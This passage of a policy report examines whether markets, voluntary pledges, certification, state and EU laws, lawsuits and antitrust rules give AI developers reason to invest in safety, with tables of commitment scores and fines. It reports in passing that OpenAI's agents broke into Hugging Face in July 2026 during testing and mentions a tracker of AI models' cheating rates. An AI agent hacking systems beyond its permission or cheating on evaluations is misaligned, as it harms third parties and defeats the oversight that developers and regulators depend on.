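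The provider has a weaker incentive because, although a safer model lets it charge higher fees, the firms keep part of the benefit. Suppose that the provider captures half of the benefit through subscription fees, that ρ = 0.5, and that the firms also invest. The provider then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the shortfall, so the final products are just as safe, but each firm pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Together, the firms would be willing to pay the provider to do more, but each bargains alone, so they don't make that deal. Free-riding among users in the media model has the same cause.

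Tsoy assumes that accidents cost a firm money and derives how much it then invests, so the paper isn't evidence that customers punish accidents. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive out the others. It therefore applies best to frequent, minor failures in established industries, and least well to a race between developers of the most advanced models.

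### The argument for certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues are much less optimistic about the market. They argue that careful companies can't prove to outsiders that they are careful, because every competitor describes itself in the same language. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after the American slang for bad used cars. When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they discount all of them equally, so a company that pays for safety teams and testing can't charge more for its product.

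Under the media model's payoffs, users who cannot tell products apart do better by adopting than by refusing only when more than two-thirds of developers are safe. Even if that many were safe at first, their share would fall until users stopped buying, because nothing would offset the cost of being safe.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that publishing more information doesn't solve the problem. A company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, a risk it could avoid by saying little. Outsiders also can't verify what companies publish. The researchers therefore propose that independent bodies certify AI systems based on their effects in real use, including evidence of their benefits, as happens in parts of healthcare and cybersecurity.

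Gray Swan's tracker, launched five months later, weakens the claim that buyers have no independent way to compare products. But it doesn't meet the demand for evidence from real use, because a low cheating rate in 25 scenarios is weak evidence about whether a hospital's patients are better off with the system.

Tsoy's model and the certification argument conflict less than they appear to. The firms in Tsoy's model don't have to recognise a safe AI model in advance, because each accident harms them afterwards. That works for failures that are common and easy to notice, but not for errors that nobody traces back to the system, or for a disaster so rare that no product has a track record to compare. Certification would be most valuable in the last two cases, but a certifier would also have the least evidence from real use there.

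Certificates also cost money, which mainly the careful companies would pay. If a certificate added 0.05 to the cost of safety in the media model, the share of users who must check would rise from 31% to 38%, even if the certificate were never wrong. The certificate would help only if it persuaded many more people to check, which is plausible for a label that takes a second to read. And if developers choose and pay their certifiers, lenient certifiers will attract business, as in the market for private regulators.

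### Data that would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be how much business a developer loses after a safety failure, compared with similar developers that had none. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a better test than the Pentagon deal, because people objected to how the AI behaved. Monthly spending by business customers on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from before July until well after, would show whether OpenAI lost contracts because of the break-in. If OpenAI lost a larger share of its revenue than it had saved by taking fewer precautions, reputation would have been a sufficient deterrent in that case.

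Gray Swan's launch offers a second test. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, publishes how much each model is used, and Axios drew on its figures for February. If ratings influence buyers, use of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash should have fallen after 1 December relative to models of similar price and age. The comparison would have to cover a short period, because developers often release new models, which draw users away for reasons unrelated to the ratings.

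Neither test would show how many buyers check, because a few large customers could account for a big fall in sales. An experiment could measure this by offering people a choice of assistants at different prices, with a safety rating that some participants see at once, some have to click to open and some have to pay for. The share who open the rating and then choose differently is an estimate of the share of users who check, and the drop in that share as the rating's price rises shows how much the price deters checking. For business buyers, contracts are better evidence than surveys because they record whether a customer demanded independent test results, and renewals show whether it left a supplier that failed them.

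## Whether public safety commitments are kept and breaches are costly

In the pledge model of Han and colleagues, competitors notice every broken pledge and slow down the developer that broke it, starting in the next round. Most real safety commitments by AI companies are public promises with no penalty for breaking them, and outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept them. Since January 2026, new laws have attached penalties to some of these promises, but a company can still avoid many of the penalties by changing a promise before breaking it.

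### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing their models, protecting the models' weights and reporting limitations. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, and gave it a point for every indicator that its own documents supported. The average score was 53%:

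| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies did best on promises that also serve their business. All 16 reported what their models can do, which doubles as advertising. Eleven published no evidence that they protect model weights, which costs money and which customers can't see. The average for that commitment was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and no full marks the average can't exceed 21%.)

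A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The scoring could also be generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company acted against the commitment elsewhere. Meta, for example, got its point on child protection for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

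The wording of the commitments made them hard to judge. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on only 76% of the scores before discussing the rest. If their errors were independent, each was wrong about 14% of the time. In Krellner and Han's model, an error rate of 5% was enough to weaken cooperation.

It is also unclear whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fit the commitments better. The study has no comparison group of companies that never signed.

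### The Seoul commitments and company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies went further, promising to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 had not published a framework by November 2025. Publication is the easiest part of the promise to check, and the commitments set no penalty for failing to publish.

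Where frameworks do exist, outsiders struggle to tell what they require. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. All scored low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural for such a young field. Many commitments were also too vague to show whether a company had kept them, which is a more serious problem for the pledge model. A company can earn some goodwill from a vague promise even if it would be hard to prove later that the company had broken it.

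Some companies have since weakened the parts that were clear. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, published the grades that seven outside reviewers gave nine AI companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The reviewers wrote that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The grades rely largely on public documents, and only five of the companies answered the institute's survey. Mistral, which got a failing grade, objected that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

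Developers have also withdrawn commitments on issues other than catastrophic risk. Wildeford writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google promised in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed bans on military uses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

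### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most discussed reversal was Anthropic's. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment.

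Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason for withdrawing the promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

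The payoffs of the race support the commercial half of this argument, but they don't show whether pausing alone would make the world less safe. Suppose each unsafe developer has an independent 60% chance of causing a disaster. With two such developers, the chance of at least one disaster is 84%. If one paused, it would fall to 60%. The pause would do harm only if it raised the other developer's risk above 84%, for example because that developer had relied on the pausing developer's safety research. Anthropic considers such an outcome likely enough to prepare for, but the policy doesn't include an estimate of how much a rival's risk would rise.

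In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also made three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | It will delay development until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
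| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | It will match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay development until it does |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

Anthropic's commitment for the case where all competitors are safe resembles the conditional pledge of Han and colleagues, and it no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor is careless. It sets no penalty for a breach, and it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of what every relevant competitor is doing. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack such evidence.

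Other developers have written similar conditions into their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. If several companies have such clauses, one release without adequate safeguards can lead them all to loosen their own.

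Soon after Anthropic's decision, the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety described this danger in its newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*. It calls the danger a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a different criticism in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, arguing that Anthropic's policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that current chatbots do.

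The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic signed and which contains no exception for careless rivals. But each company sets its own thresholds under that promise, so a breach would be difficult to prove.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety and others released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using safety as a brand while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, but "quietly" is a poor description of the February change, because Anthropic (2026) published the new policy with a post explaining it.

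*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, but the share sale still raised more than $81 billion, a record. The weaker pledges evidently didn't deter investors. Some may even have welcomed them, because a company that has promised to pause may have to give up revenue.

The company could still pause after dropping the promise, and it delayed training its next model that same month. But a delay that a company chooses for itself gives its rivals less assurance than a binding pledge, because they can't count on the company to delay again.

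### How a promise becomes enforceable

Consumer protection law has long allowed governments to act against a company that misleads its customers, which can include claiming to take a safety precaution and not taking it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using this power to investigate AI developers. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act. Instead, it obtains an order, and violating that order leads to fines.

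Newer laws require the largest developers to make safety promises in the first place. They stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Law | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration of developers has opened | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
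| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | For the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |

The dates and duties for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois's audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

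California's SB 53 turns a company's own promise into a legal duty. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its published framework or makes a materially false statement about how well it complies. The state doesn't prescribe what the framework must promise. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they know most about the technology, while officials check their claims and collect evidence for later policy.

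Under SB 53, large developers can't escape penalties by refusing to pledge, as they can in the pledge model, but they can write an undemanding pledge. They can also revise it without the state's permission, though they must publish any materially changed version and their reasons within 30 days. The law therefore penalises a company for breaking a promise but not for openly withdrawing it, as Anthropic did in February.

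A company can also separate its most ambitious promises from those the law enforces. According to a footnote in its policy, Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Enforcing those documents does not hold Anthropic to the broader policy, although a false statement about that policy could still count as deception.

The EU relies less on voluntary pledges because its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but remains subject to the Act.

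The audits in Illinois address the problem that Wang and colleagues encountered: outsiders can see only what a company chooses to publish. An auditor with access to internal records could check, for example, promises about the security of model weights, but the check would be unreliable if developers could choose a lenient auditor.

### Fines and the cost of safety

Under the RAISE Act, the highest fine for a first violation is $1 million, and it rises to $3 million for later ones. SB 53 also sets a limit of $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, the company earns the maximum fines very quickly:

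| Highest fine | Amount | Time in which Anthropic takes in this much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of RAISE | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Later violation of RAISE | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide annual revenue | about $2 billion | 11 days |

If Anthropic could skip only precautions costing 1% of its revenue, it would save $170 million a quarter, which is 170 times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. To cancel that saving, the state would have to prove 58 violations every quarter and get the maximum fine for each. These state fines barely change the cost gap between safe and unsafe developers. They matter even less in a short race, where the expected penalty has to be many times the cost of safety to deter unsafe development.

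A $1 million fine is a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the fine is 0.2% of that. It is still unlikely to deter a company from skipping an expensive precaution, but it may be enough to make the company publish a document or report an incident on time, which costs little.

If a developer expected a 10% chance of paying the full European fine of 3% of its revenue, the expected penalty would be 0.3% of revenue, so precautions that cost less than that would be worthwhile. More expensive precautions would be worthwhile only if the chance of detection were higher or there were some other penalty.

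Political pressure helps explain why the state penalties are so small. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability. A low fine is less of a flaw if the law's main purpose is to gather evidence, as *Trust but Verify* describes it, but the law then depends on other institutions to act on that evidence.

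### Lawsuits and lost business

A single failure can prompt several government responses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

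California sued OpenAI in November. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it withheld information about other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

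OpenAI may also have broken a more formal promise. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a report by POLITICO, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when California cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Such an agreement is closer to the pledge model than a blog post is, because the other party can go to court and the company can't rewrite it alone.

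Damages and penalties in such cases could far exceed the fines in the new safety laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm it attributes to ChatGPT, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted every affected user as a separate violation, the penalties alone could reach $1 billion for 100,000 users. If it counted each misleading statement once, they might total less than $1 million.

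A court order could delay a developer as well as cost it money. In November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's law on unfair business practices. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July break-in and a series of later incidents. Claims Journal reports that the groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Such an order would work like the punishment in the pledge model. In a race for a large prize, it would deter developers far more than any of the fines above, but it is much harder to win, because judges would have to halt a major industry on the basis of contested predictions.

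Voluntary commitments can make ordinary negligence suits easier to win. When courts decide whether a company took reasonable care, they often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford points out that a precaution most developers have promised can become the standard a court applies to the rest. By the same logic, if the leading developers all drop a precaution, an injured person will find it harder to show that a careful company would have taken it. The threat of such suits also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

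Besides being fined, a developer that breaks a commitment may lose contracts. OpenAI's deal with the Department of War was worth up to $200 million, so losing a customer that size could cost 200 times as much as a first fine in New York. A company that sells to governments or hospitals may therefore fear a public finding of wrongdoing more than the fine. This deterrent works only if customers have a better alternative. When the four leading developers all weaken the same commitment, a buyer who cares about it can't punish one by switching to another.

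A developer can be sued or lose contracts for breaking a safety commitment only if somebody finds out. The July break-in was hard to hide because it hit another company. A test that goes wrong inside the developer's own network may never become public if the developer doesn't report it. Lawsuits are also slow. California filed its complaint about four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years. By then, a developer that broke its commitments may already have won the race.

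### Joint pledges and antitrust law

Pledges would work better in the model if rivals made them to one another, but such agreements can be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply, because customers then get less or pay more. An agreement to develop AI more slowly can look like such a restriction even if its purpose is safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an unlawful agreement to slow AI development. The subscribers cite the companies' public support for slowing down as evidence of the agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had replied that safety work did not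 need to wait for one.

Public statements by several executives aren't in themselves an agreement, since companies may lawfully reach the same decision independently. Anthropic uses this freedom in the competitor clauses of its policy, which announce how it will respond if its rivals are careful. Its rivals can do the same without signing anything. But the more closely such announcements fit together, the easier it is for a plaintiff to argue that the companies are coordinating.

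Punishing a pledge-breaker by refusing to collaborate with it raises another legal problem. A company can usually choose its own partners, but if several competitors agree to shut out another, a court may treat this as an illegal boycott. Their legal risk increases with the strength of the penalty they can impose as a group.

The usual reply is that companies don't need an antitrust exemption, because regulators can tell them in advance what is allowed. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance could confirm, for example, that developers may share information about dangerous capabilities or agree on testing methods, since neither restricts anyone's output, but a joint promise to pause training would be much harder to approve.

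Guidance also protects companies less than an exemption would. It sets out how officials intend to use their powers, but it doesn't stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September case. An exemption passed by Congress could stop such suits, although companies might then use safety as a cover for keeping prices high or new competitors out. A law that requires every developer to take the same precautions avoids the problem, because companies that obey it have not made an agreement with one another.

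### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried a joint pledge without penalties decades earlier. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The main US trade association responded by requiring its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes of practice on areas such as pollution, accident prevention and dealing with local communities. In its early years, the programme had no independent inspections or explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

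In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of the programme's members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to the programme. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

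King and Lenox interpret this as opportunism. A dirty company could share in the programme's good name without paying to clean up, and nobody would expel it. Pledge-breakers behave the same way in Han and colleagues' model when punishment is weak. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that plants owned by members emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by other companies.

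Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, attracted polluters because they had the most to gain from its reputation, whereas the first companies to sign the White House AI commitments also scored best on them. But these scores measure what companies publish about themselves, and a chemical company could have scored well on such a measure while its emissions stayed high.

Chemical manufacturers weren't racing for a single prize, and they still broke a promise that nobody enforced. Developers of advanced AI have a stronger temptation to break theirs. But a handful of large AI companies can watch one another more easily than well over a hundred chemical manufacturers could.

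King and Lenox could test the programme only because a 1986 US law required plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they had joined. AI has no comparable record yet. The incident reports required by California and New York could become one if companies report fully and officials let researchers use the data. Researchers could then compare how systems from developers with strong and weak frameworks behaved, instead of relying on what the companies wrote.
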